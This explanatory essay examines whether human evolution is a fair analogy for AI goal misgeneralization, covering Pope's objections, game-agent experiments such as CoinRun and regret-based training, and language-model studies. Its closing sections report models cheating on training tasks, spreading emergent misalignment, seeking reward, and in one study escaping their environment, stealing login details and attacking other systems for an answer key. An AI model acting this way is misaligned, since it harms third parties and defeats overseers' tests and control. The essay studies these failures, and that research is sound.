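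## Are modern people old minds in new conditions, or newly trained minds?

Modern people are partly old minds in new conditions and partly newly trained minds. The circuits that make sugar and sex rewarding are old and now operate in conditions unlike those that shaped them. But people acquire almost all their knowledge, and most of their particular tastes and ambitions, after birth. Pope thinks this learning makes the human story nearly useless as a warning about AI. His objection is serious because he accepts the history of sugar and contraception and disputes only what it is an example of.

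### Two training runs

In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope compares people with AI systems at three levels.

| Level | In people | In AI systems | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Genome | Training code | Sets up the learning process |
| Middle | Connectome | Weights | Stores what the learner has learned |
| Bottom | Activations | Activations | Applies that learning to the present situation |

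The connectome is the pattern of connections between a brain's neurons. Weights are the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned, and activations are the temporary signals that pass through a brain or network as it handles an input. Pope adds that genes do wire up a few behaviours directly, such as the heartbeat and probably the reflex of pulling back from a hot stove. Genes also influence people's values through reward circuits, but he thinks the values themselves form at the middle level, during life.

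A little notation makes the objection exact. Let g be a genome and e the conditions in which a person grows up. Growth and learning turn these into a connectome w:

w = L(g, e)

The connectome then determines what the person does in a situation s. When a company deploys an AI without training it further, w stays fixed and only s changes. Between the Stone Age and today, g stayed much the same while e changed, so people ended up with a different w. Stone Age people grew up where gazelle was the rewarding food, and modern people grow up where ice cream is, but no one moved from the first environment to the second. Pope calls the two upbringings separate training runs, and is not surprised that they produced different tastes.

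One commenter replied that the ice cream example was always about people departing from evolution's goal, and agreed that nothing had gone wrong inside the individual brain. The commenter contrasted this with someone who applies a learned lesson where it doesn't hold, such as a person who learns from ice cream to enjoy licking cold things and then licks a metal pole in winter.

An AI can learn a bad behaviour because its trainers rewarded it, or for some other reason, such as a misleading coincidence in the training data. People like ice cream because eating it rewarded them, so Pope thinks the example has little to do with the scenarios that worry people most, in which an AI behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards. Another commenter accepted this but expected developers to reward many things they don't want, because a simple measure of success is easier to set up than a correct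 one.

### Does the comparison exaggerate the danger?

Pope also argues that the behavior of two systems trained on different data will usually differ more than the behavior of one system tested on both kinds of data. If so, anyone who treats the Stone Age as training and modern life as deployment will overestimate how much AIs change after training.

He is probably right about the amount of difference, but that is a poor measure of danger. A driver who learned in Britain and still keeps to the left in France hasn't changed her behaviour, but she causes a head-on crash. British and French drivers keep to opposite sides of the road at home, and both arrive safely. The danger depends on whether the behaviour still serves its purpose. Fresh training in the new conditions often helps with that, which is why developers retrain systems on new data.

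If the brain had rewarded inclusive fitness, learning in modern conditions should have brought modern people closer to it. It didn't, because the brain kept rewarding sweetness and sex. Pope describes an equivalent arrangement for AI.

1. Developers start with a population of untrained models.
2. They train the models using a reward function F.
3. They score the trained models on some other measure, C.
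4. They adjust F so that the next population will score better on C, and start again.

In the human case, F is the set of inherited rewards and C is fitness. If F comes to reward things that merely correlate with a high score on C, a fresh population that learns from the same F in a new environment may do badly on C. Pope uses this example to show how odd evolution's method was, and how unlike ordinary AI training. But the example depends on the new environment, because in the old one a fresh population would have scored about as well as the one before.

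Pope's claim is more convincing about stability. A network with fixed weights will usually keep behaving recognisably, while a different upbringing can give a person quite different tastes. Even so, separate training runs can have a lot in common. In one reply to the evolution argument, an imagined anthropologist 100,000 years ago notices that people feel empathy, care for their children and want revenge on those who hurt them. The anthropologist might have predicted that all this would survive great changes in culture, and would have been right, because similar reward circuits produced similar values in very different conditions.

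The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a passage that Pope quotes, accepted the idea of fresh training runs but was not reassured by it. If what people value depends on the details of their upbringing, then what an AI values may depend on the details of its training, and companies keep training more capable models with new data and new techniques. Pope lists among the trivial lessons of evolution that a fresh system trained on different data will behave differently. That may be trivial, but it matters to a developer who reuses a reward function that worked for one model to train the next in conditions where nobody has checked it.

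People can also reject the comparison with evolution and still worry about AI. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) reviews the debate over whether an AI's abilities might suddenly outgrow the methods that had kept it aligned with human aims. The review calls human evolution a poor analogy for AI training and offers another, but its conclusion is still mostly pessimistic.

### What did selection train?

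The main reply to Pope is that selection kept or discarded genomes, not connectomes. It therefore trained the genome, or more exactly the function L(g, ·), which takes in an upbringing and produces an adult. Selection tuned g on Stone Age upbringings, so modern upbringings are a distribution shift, a new kind of input to the same function.

Pope himself comes close to this description when he says that human evolution produces a tendency in newborns to learn certain behaviours in a given environment, and not really the behaviour of individual people. That tendency is L(g, ·), and it now operates in environments where it was never under selection.

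One commenter put the reply in machine-learning terms, saying that two rules can give the same answers on every training example but different answers about ice cream. Pope asked, "What training data?" He argued that modern people have never been in the ancestral environment, so their training data is their own lives, which include ice cream. He added that evolution's "intent" is irrelevant because developers can choose both the data and the rewards, while evolution could choose neither. The commenter answered that selection over generations and learning over a lifetime can both count as training.

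The two descriptions are compatible and suit different purposes. Looking at the genome makes sense when explaining why people departed from inclusive fitness, because fitness has shaped only the genome. But Pope is right that a whole modern person is a bad model for predicting what an AI with fixed weights will do in new situations.

Part of a modern person fits the description of an old mind in new conditions much better than the whole person does. Selection shaped the circuit that rewards sweetness, and people inherit it more or less unchanged. When a molecule that no ancestor tasted sets off this circuit, an old mechanism is responding to a new input without any retraining. Another commenter argued that this is the part to worry about, because the brain's evaluating circuits hold the core values, and the rest of the brain mostly works out how to satisfy them.

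### Would selecting behaviour directly have worked better?

A reader of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* expected that people would have departed from fitness even if evolution had selected behaviour directly instead of through reward circuits. The argument is that many proxy goals fit complicated data equally well, just as many curves pass through the same few points on a graph. Most of those curves go wrong away from the points. Unless the learner happens to lean towards the right goal, it will probably end up with one that fails in new conditions, whether its behaviour is selected directly or through reward circuits.

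Pope strongly disagreed, arguing that which curve a learner settles on depends largely on how its adjustable parts map onto behaviour. Evolution adjusts genes, which mostly set up rewards and habits of learning, while training a neural network adjusts weights, which can specify particular behaviours far more directly. If evolution selected behaviour directly, it would amount to repeated random search. Pope regards that as a crude version of gradient descent, because it tries changes blindly and keeps the ones that help, whereas gradient descent calculates which changes will help. Such a process might generalise much as neural networks do, and human history would be no guide to it.

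The reader replied that a different mapping will of course give different results, but that this is no reason to expect good ones. Anyone who expects neural networks to tend towards the intended goal should explain why.

Counting the possible goals can't settle this. Suppose 100 rules fit the training data perfectly and only one of them is the intended rule. If a learner is equally likely to land on any of them, its chance of getting the intended rule is 1%. But if it is 99 times as likely to land on the intended rule as on any particular rival, the chance is

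99 / (99 + 99) = 50%

The dispute is therefore about how strongly networks are biased and in which direction, which can't be settled by counting proxy goals or levels.

Pope does offer a reason to expect AI training to favour the intended goal. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not favour circuits that made people care about it. He compares evolution's task to landing a plane at a particular airport by adjusting only the shape of its fuselage at takeoff, without knowing where the airport is. An AI that learns from human writing will presumably have a concept of human values during training. This is an advantage over the human case because training could make the AI care about those values, but having the concept doesn't ensure that it will. Critics generally expect a very capable AI to understand human values, and fear that it won't care about them.

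The aquatic insects that lay their eggs on solar panels are close to a natural case of direct selection on behaviour. If their response is inborn, the two-training-runs objection doesn't apply to them, yet selection still gave them a proxy for water that fails on solar panels. This supports the claim that direct selection would also have failed. It is weaker evidence about gradient descent, because selection, unlike gradient descent, doesn't calculate which changes will help, and an insect's brain can't hold a concept of what water is good for.

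According to Pope, an observation supports a theory only when it would be less likely if the theory were false. He states this principle when discussing the sudden growth in human abilities, and it also underlies his view that the human departure from inclusive fitness is no evidence about direct training.

Mowshowitz answered by imagining the opposite history. If people had turned out to care mainly about spreading their genes, and civilisation had grown slowly and steadily, optimists would surely have counted that in their favour. Its absence must then count against them. Pope replied that such a world is close to impossible. Both can be right, because the size of the effect depends on how likely that world ever was. Say, purely for illustration, that the chance of people pursuing fitness was 2% if direct training generally works and 1% if it generally doesn't. Seeing that they don't pursue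 it multiplies the odds that direct training fails by

0.99 / 0.98 ≈ 1.01

which is hardly worth mentioning. On numbers like these, the human departure is very weak evidence about direct training, even though it is a good illustration of how a proxy can fail.

### Is a conversation a model's lifetime?

Pope's table pairs a person's lifetime of learning with the training of a network's weights. The commenter who wrote about f and g suggested pairing training with evolution instead, and a person's lifetime of learning with what a trained language model learns from its context, the text it is currently processing. The model can learn this way without any change to its weights. For instance, it might be given a made-up rule at the start of a conversation and apply it correctly from then on.

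If the pairing is right, the two-training-runs argument is far less reassuring. A deployed model would then resemble a modern person quite closely, with an old, fixed part in new conditions and new learning on top. Each conversation would be another upbringing, and developers would not supervise most of them.

The commenter acknowledged, though, that people inherit little of what they know about the world and learn most of it during life, whereas a language model learns most of what it knows in training and comparatively little from any one context. The commenter thought this difference might make matters worse, because training would mix facts about the world with whatever functions as rewards.

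In 2023 Pope also doubted that a model could learn very much from context, and thought such learning worked best in situations like those the model had already seen in training. A pure language model given a few examples can classify images, but very badly, while direct training on images can make it good at the task. The pairing therefore fits best where a model works for a long time and discovers much for itself. Even then, developers, unlike evolution, can include long tasks in training, score what the model does at the end, and adjust the weights that led to it.

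Another commenter argued that once an AI learns from its own experience in the world, humans no longer control its rewards, which puts developers in exactly the same position as evolution. Someone replied that a deployed system doesn't have to update itself. Developers could log events it failed to predict, add them to a simulator, and retrain the system there in batches, with rewards they control.

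### An adult who moves to the city, and a child born there

Suppose a woman grows up in a foraging band, moves to a city at 25, and a few years later has a daughter, who grows up there. The daughter is a fresh training run in Pope's sense, but her mother isn't, because the mother's mind had already formed in other conditions when she arrived.

| | If upbringing matters most | If inherited drives matter most |
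|---|---|---|
| Sweet food | The mother keeps many of her old tastes, and the daughter has the sweeter diet | Both soon eat much more sugar than relatives who stayed behind |
| Family size | The mother still wants a large family, and the daughter wants a small one | Both respond in much the same way to the cost of children and to contraception |

Pope's view is closer to the left-hand column but doesn't fully match it. He thinks rewards keep training people throughout life, so he would expect the mother to acquire a taste for ice cream soon after trying some. People who look at the genome can accept that much depends on childhood, as long as the same genes led to more children in the old conditions. The comparison can show how much of the departure requires a new upbringing and how much happens as soon as an adult meets new conditions, but it can't prove either description wrong.

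Demographers who study migrants call the two possibilities socialisation and adaptation. Under socialisation, migrants keep the family size they grew up to expect, and under adaptation they adjust to the place where they now live. Both effects are hard to isolate, because people who choose to migrate may already have wanted smaller families, and the move itself can delay a birth. Comparing sisters who arrived in the same city at different ages would remove some of these other influences. If upbringing matters most, a sister who came at four should want fewer children than one who came at twenty.

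When conditions changed around people who did not move, the results can't be skewed by who chooses to move. British sugar consumption jumped after rationing ended, which fits the right-hand column because the people eating more were already adults. However, many of them had eaten sweets before the war and were returning to an old habit. Upbringing also seems to matter, if sweet food in infancy really did shape what people ate decades later.

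Sucralose is a clearer case. People who were already adults when it was discovered had formed their tastes without it, yet some later came to like it in coffee. They didn't need to grow up with it to enjoy sweetness without calories.

The evidence for upbringing is stronger for family size. Family size in Europe declined along language lines, which suggests that people learned from each other how many children to want. Romania's ban on abortion seems to show that this wish can be hard to change once learned.

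The first women to take the pill had all grown up without it, so their minds were already trained when the option appeared. They used it to have the small families that many of them already wanted. Judged by their own wishes, what they had learned worked very well in the new conditions, which is the kind of stability Pope expects from a trained system. Using the pill took them further from inclusive fitness because they had never wanted fitness itself.

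## Do directly trained agents also pursue the wrong goal in new conditions?

Directly trained agents sometimes pursue the wrong goal in new conditions, and the clearest examples come from simple video games. A game agent is a neural network that receives the state of the game, often as a picture, and chooses a move. It is trained directly, with no genome or inherited drive between the score and the behaviour. Researchers write the reward themselves, so they can make it exactly right and rule out a faulty reward as the cause of any failure.

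### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. A level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the video game CoinRun for the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralization. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout training, but running to the right had earned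 as much of it as going for the coin.

Success rates can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin often bumps into it anyway. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way got 59.1% of randomly placed coins, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their agent scored almost the same as before.

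Langosco's group then varied the share of training levels that had a randomly placed coin. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. The agent had already received plenty of feedback, having practised on an enormous number of levels with the coin at the end, but it had lacked levels in which running right and getting the coin required different moves.

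The new training levels didn't have to resemble every test level. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to get coins from anywhere in a level. But a little variety helped much less in a maze game that Langosco and colleagues tried. A mouse trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

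CoinRun shows that two-level optimization isn't necessary for goal misgeneralization, although its training method does have two linked parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow. The critic's predictions help train the actor, somewhat as an inherited drive helps train a person. In CoinRun the critic predicted the most reward at the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The actor had learned something different. When the researchers let it pass through the end wall, it kept going right, past the place the critic rated highest, in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

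So the actor and the critic had learned different proxies. This still isn't two-level optimization of the kind people undergo. The critic learned from the real reward in the same training run as the actor, whereas nothing in a person's life corrects the genes that make sugar rewarding.

### A goal or a habit

Calling "run to the right" a goal may seem generous to a small network. Langosco's group define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One is that something seeking a reward produced the path, and the other is that a fixed set of reactions produced it. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over many possible rewards or many possible sets of reactions. The agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new conditions and, on average,

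p(τ | reward-seeking) > p(τ | fixed reactions)

The researchers checked the definition on paths they generated themselves in a small grid. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that paths heading for the goal's old location were reward-seeking, compared with 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, so the conclusion about CoinRun is based on observing the agent's behavior.

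Shah's group add that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions. They test this by asking whether a little extra training would be enough to make it do so. Neither definition requires the network to contain a representation of a goal. That makes the comparison with people less exact, since people can often describe what they want, but it doesn't affect whether a trainer gets the intended behaviour.

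### Monsters, shields and apples

Someone who blames sparse feedback for the human departure could object that CoinRun's feedback is also sparse, with at most one reward per level. Rewards come much more often in Monster Gridworld, a game that Shah and colleagues designed. The agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one each time a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. The best plan is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, and then collect apples.

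The researchers trained some agents on games of 25 steps and tested them on games of 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well in training. In the longer games, the agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples than they could have. The failure was partial, since they still collected more apples than an agent that pursued only shields would have.

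Agents trained on games of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200. The 25-step agents failed because they had seldom seen a board without monsters. They didn't lack practice, since every group trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its scores had stopped improving. The agents also caused the distribution shift themselves by destroying the monsters, much as people changed their own environment by inventing contraceptives and soft drinks.

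### When a proxy can pass training

A proxy goal can survive training if cases that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare enough, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out how rare. In their main example, a mouse in a maze earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The proxy goal is to reach that corner.

A maze is non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the corner is also a best way of pursuing the cheese. It is distinguishing, with gap C, if at least one best way of pursuing the corner earns a cheese score more than C below the maximum. All scores are between 0 and 1, and four numbers describe the problem.

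- α is the share of distinguishing mazes in training.
- β is their share in deployment, and is larger than α.
- C is the gap just defined.
- ε is the tolerance, meaning how far below the best possible average score training may stop.

By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, there is a policy (a complete rule for choosing moves) that scores within ε of the best in training, but in deployment pursues the proxy perfectly and scores more than β × C below the best.

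The proof constructs such a policy, which here is a mouse that always pursues the corner in a way that loses it more than C points in every distinguishing maze. It loses no points in other mazes and at most 1 point in each distinguishing maze, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. The same was true of the pleasure rule when protected sex was rare. In deployment, the mouse loses more than C in a share β of the mazes. If β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, its average loss there is more than 0.45.

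The theorem shows only that such a policy could pass. Whether training produces it depends on the network's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the training data about equally well.

### Training on the mazes where the agent does worst

Theorem 2 concerns a different training method, minimax regret. An agent's regret in a maze is the best possible score there minus the agent's own score. An opponent chooses the mazes where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to make that highest regret as small as possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. The opponent therefore keeps placing the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

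According to the theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible will score within ε of the best in deployment, whatever the mixture of these mazes. The proof has three steps.

1. The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy could make the best moves in every maze. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0.
2. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every maze.
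3. Its average regret is then at most ε in any mixture of mazes.

The share α has dropped out. However rare distinguishing mazes are in the ordinary supply, a perfect opponent will find them.

The opponent has to select mazes for high regret, not just for low scores. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an opponent that selected for low scores, and it filled its store with mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. In most runs, about 80% of the stored mazes were impossible, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes, and the mouse didn't learn to solve even familiar mazes. An impossible maze has zero regret because no mouse could do better, so selecting for high regret doesn't favor it.

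The guarantee assumes that trainers can train the agent on distinguishing mazes once they find them, and that the reward is correct in those mazes. Both assumptions are easy to satisfy when the trainer has written the game. Outside games, the second may be harder to satisfy, because the rare cases in which a proxy differs from the goal are also the ones a designer is least likely to have considered when writing the reward. The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see everything that matters about its situation.

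### How many distinguishing mazes were enough?

The same researchers then trained agents on three games. The first was the game with cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and the proxy was to reach the dish. The third was a version of a game from Langosco and colleagues. The agent uses keys to open chests, and only chests earn a reward. Keys are scarce in most training mazes, so collecting every key is a good strategy there, but it wastes time in mazes with ten keys and three chests.

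The experiments compared two kinds of training while varying the share of distinguishing mazes from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training draws mazes at random from a fixed mixture. Regret-based training stores the mazes with the highest regret and trains the agent on them, and its more advanced version also makes edited copies of them. The average scores show roughly the share at which each kind of training stops producing agents that follow the proxy.

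| Game | Share that ordinary training needed | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Every version worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Most versions worked at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | The best version worked at every share tested above zero, but one version did worse than ordinary training |

The best version of regret-based training did well in all three games, even when only one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing. But it relied on a separate program to solve each maze and calculate the best possible score, and developers seldom have such a program. The version that did badly with keys and chests had to estimate the best possible score from the highest score the agent had reached so far. Agents rarely reached a high score by luck in that game's distinguishing mazes, so the estimates were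 too low and the opponent failed to pick out those mazes.

When the original supply contained no distinguishing mazes, the opponent usually had none to use. The exception was a version that could edit mazes by moving the cheese or changing the number of keys. It created its own distinguishing mazes, so it still worked.

More training could partly make up for a low share of distinguishing mazes. In the dish game, agents given ordinary training at a share of 0.1% still followed the proxy after 200 million steps, but the problem gradually went away as training continued towards 1,500 million. If both kinds of maze take about the same number of steps, 1,500 million steps at that share include 1.5 million in distinguishing mazes, close to the 2 million that a 1% share provides in 200 million steps. Perhaps the number of distinguishing cases matters as much as their share. At still lower shares,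 extra training helped less and less, and even 1,500 million steps of ordinary training didn't match what most regret-based versions achieved in 200 million.

### The effect of inductive bias

The dish game also gives unusually direct evidence about inductive bias. The network receives each maze as a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing is. In the main experiment, the cheese had one grid and the dish had six identical ones, which made the dish easier to learn about. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the dish only one grid, even ordinary training was fairly resistant to the proxy at small shares of distinguishing mazes. Adding grids for the dish made training much more vulnerable, even with the same reward and share of distinguishing mazes.

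Coverage and inductive bias therefore both affect whether a directly trained agent learns a proxy, and no single share of training cases that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal is enough to prevent this in general. The 1% figure for the dish game would probably have been lower if the researchers hadn't made the dish so prominent.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied inductive bias on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black ring. Twelve agents learned one goal each, and the other 96 learned one goal and then another. The researchers then put every agent in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first across 100 attempts. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

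The agents had not been trained to choose between two such objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to fit a score for each object, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing.

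Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did, and agents favoured crosses most strongly. An agent that had learned to reach one object and then another kept some preference for the features of the first, even if the second shared none of them. If both goals were red, the agent came to favour red more strongly and learned less about the new shape. But the order of the goals had a limited effect, since a model that ignored it predicted the agents' choices almost as well as one that included it.

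Most of these tests have no right answer. For example, someone who trains an agent to reach red crosses may not have decided whether it should prefer a blue cross or a red ring. The experiment therefore shows how goals extend to new cases, but doesn't measure how often they go wrong. It also used one network design and trained each agent only once.

Langosco and colleagues got the opposite result for shape and colour. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Both groups used convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, so the type of network wasn't enough to predict which feature an agent would follow. A developer would probably have to test the particular system.

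### Agents that keep learning

A directly trained agent that still receives feedback after conditions change should recover much faster than people have. Shah and colleagues tested something close to this with an agent that never stopped training. The agent earned a point for each tree it chopped down, and trees grew back faster when more were standing.

At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became competent, it cleared almost every tree in most copies of the game and then received almost no reward for a long time. Gradient descent eventually corrected the behaviour, so that the agent left trees alone when few remained, and both the forest and the rewards recovered. In another version, trees could not grow back once they had all gone. The agent still cut them all down, and later feedback could not help.

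Direct training didn't prevent the failure, but it ended the failure where recovery was still possible. This fits Christiano's argument that retraining repairs mistakes as long as no single mistake does too much damage. It also supports part of the two-level explanation, because people get no such correction within a lifetime.

However, the feedback has to change the network. Shah's group describe another agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing it for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always went the wrong way. The agent followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included its recent rewards, which it could have used to notice the mistake. It had never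 trained with a partner that was wrong.

### Sparse and frequent rewards

These failures occurred with rewards of very different density.

| Game | When the agent received a reward or penalty in training |
|---|---|
| CoinRun | At most once per level, which could last 1,000 steps |
| Cheese in the corner | At most once per maze, which could last 128 steps |
| Keys and chests | At each chest it opened |
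| Monster Gridworld | At each apple and each hit from a monster |
| Coloured spheres | At each correct or incorrect visit |
| Brown and Young's mazes | At every step, as a penalty of 0.1 until the agent reached the object |

The failures with monsters and spheres are evidence against the strong two-level explanation, which predicts that agents with direct training and frequent feedback will rarely or never pursue a proxy. Researchers designed many of these games to produce such failures, so the results don't show how common they are. Frequent feedback also isn't always informative. In Brown and Young's mazes, a penalty at every step teaches an agent to hurry, but not whether to go by the object's colour or its shape.

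None of these experiments varied only the density of the reward. The games also differ in networks, tasks and available proxies, so comparing the rows of the table can't isolate the effect of density. A cleaner test would train two agents on the same CoinRun levels and give one of them a small extra reward for every step towards the coin. If the coin were always at the right-hand end, almost every step to the right would earn that reward, so that agent would have no more reason than the other to learn about the coin.

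Reward density could still matter in another way, because Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy may be easier to learn when it is achieved more often than the intended goal. An agent that needs keys to open chests gets keys sooner than it gets rewards, which may be why it learned to collect keys. If so, rewarding the intended goal more often would remove some of the proxy's advantage, though they didn't test this.

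All of these agents also learned only from their games. An agent in CoinRun has no concept of a coin unless it learns one in training, and training does little to teach it one when the coin is always at the end of the level. Pope's hope that an AI will learn the intended goal depends partly on the AI already having the relevant concepts from human writing, and games like these can't test that.

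## How do directly trained language models behave in new conditions?

Directly trained language models often behave well in new conditions, but some that behave well in conversation will cheat or attack computer systems when they work on their own. Some of these failures came from a change of conditions, some from training that rewarded the wrong thing, and the most serious from both. Unlike game agents, language models learn concepts such as honesty and harm from human writing before anyone trains them to behave well.

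### How direct and how frequent is the feedback?

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model predicts existing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model gave the correct token a probability of p, its penalty for that token is

−ln p

which is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make the penalties smaller. A 1,000-token article produces about 1,000 scores, so the feedback could hardly be denser. But the scores measure only how well the model predicts text, including text in which people behave badly.

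Developers then usually train the model on example conversations and score it in the same way on every token of the example answers. This is called supervised fine-tuning.

Many developers also train on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a rating r, to their choices. Under the standard formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

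1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so if A's rating is 2 points higher, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly, and usually gets one rating per answer.

In *IABIED Book Review*, McAleese compares this arrangement to evolution's two levels. The comparison identifies a real danger, because a reward model can be wrong about situations that nobody asked people to judge. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Researchers there wanted to train a model on examples of an AI resisting the temptation to act unethically. Training worked even less well when they chose the examples with their reward model than when they simply checked that the AI had resisted. They think the reward model was a poor guide to good behaviour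 in such a situation.

Developers still have an advantage over selection, because they fit a reward model directly to judgements about behaviour. Selection acted on inherited rewards only through the number of descendants people left after learning from them.

Feedback is sparsest in reinforcement learning on long tasks. A model might take hundreds of steps to repair a program and then get a single pass-or-fail score from the program's tests. That score carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. Common methods then make every step of an attempt that passes more likely, including any cheating.

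A model may also write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. Some of Pope's readers see this as another two-level process, with training as the outer level and the reasoning as a kind of lifetime. Pope had argued that AI would repeat the sudden growth in human abilities, for the same reasons, only if developers built an inner learner whose goal didn't refer to human values, let it do billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and left it unsupervised. Long reasoning on hard problems arguably comes close to meeting these conditions. The reply is that training can change the weights in response to what the reasoning contains, whereas selection can't write a person's experiences into the genome. A model also starts each chain of reasoning with everything it has learned about human values. Developers give up part of this advantage if they score only the final result.

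All these kinds of training are direct, but they differ greatly in feedback density, from one score per token to one per long task.

### Training on bad examples

When a model misbehaves in new conditions, the reward is the cause if similar behaviour scored well in training. If training instead scored everything correctly but included no cases like the new one, the cause is the change in conditions.

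In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful, deceptive or extreme. The figure rose to 65% when the questions were worded like a coding task.

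This training gave feedback on every token, but sparse feedback can have the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments in which reinforcement learning rewarded incorrect answers in narrow subjects. The models received only a single number for each answer and still became misaligned in many other areas. In both cases the main problem was what training rewarded, and denser feedback would only have taught the bad behaviour more precisely.

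However, nobody had rewarded these models for praising Nazis. The second set of experiments suggests that broad misalignment is easy to cause because the model already represents something like it. If so, concepts from human writing can make a fault in training worse. A model that has read about many kinds of people may, when trained on insecure code, learn to act like someone who would write it, and such a person might do other bad things too.

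Dubiński and colleagues tested whether ordinary helpful answers would cancel out the effect of insecure code by training GPT-4o on a mixture of the two. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when they instructed it to format its answers as a computer program. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous recipes, all of them for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

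The bad examples caused the misalignment here too. The change of conditions affected only where it appeared, which could easily mislead a developer who tested the model on ordinary questions. Adding good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, a model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time even in the coding format, though that was still about ten times the rate without that format.

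### Cheating during training

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied training closer to what companies use for their products. Their models learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning, and then misbehaved in other ways. The researchers tried to correct this with preference training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misbehaviour remained on some tests in which the models worked as agents, taking actions with software tools.

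Both causes contributed to this failure. The reward gave high scores to cheating. Safety training then corrected the behavior in chat, but the correction didn't carry over to agentic work, which the training hadn't covered. There would have been much less to correct without the faulty reward, and the correction might have worked if the safety training had included agentic tasks.

MacDiarmid's group also reduced the misalignment that spread to other tasks by 75–90% without changing the reward, by saying in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. Presumably this made the model less likely to learn that it was the kind of system that breaks rules. In simpler experiments, though, Dubiński and colleagues found that bad behaviour could return when a later prompt resembled the one used in training, and sometimes when the later prompt had the opposite meaning.

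A model that learns to cheat may come to pursue high scores in general. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking, and describes a model that predicts what its grader will reward and acts accordingly. High scores are a proxy goal. Pursuing them leads to the intended behaviour when the grader is right, but if the grader makes mistakes, a model can score higher by seeking reward than by doing the task properly, so more training strengthens the proxy goal.

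In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated security exercises, the trained model broke out of its permitted environment, stole login details and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The original model never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model behaved well in tests where there was no obvious grader and misbehaving would not earn a high score.

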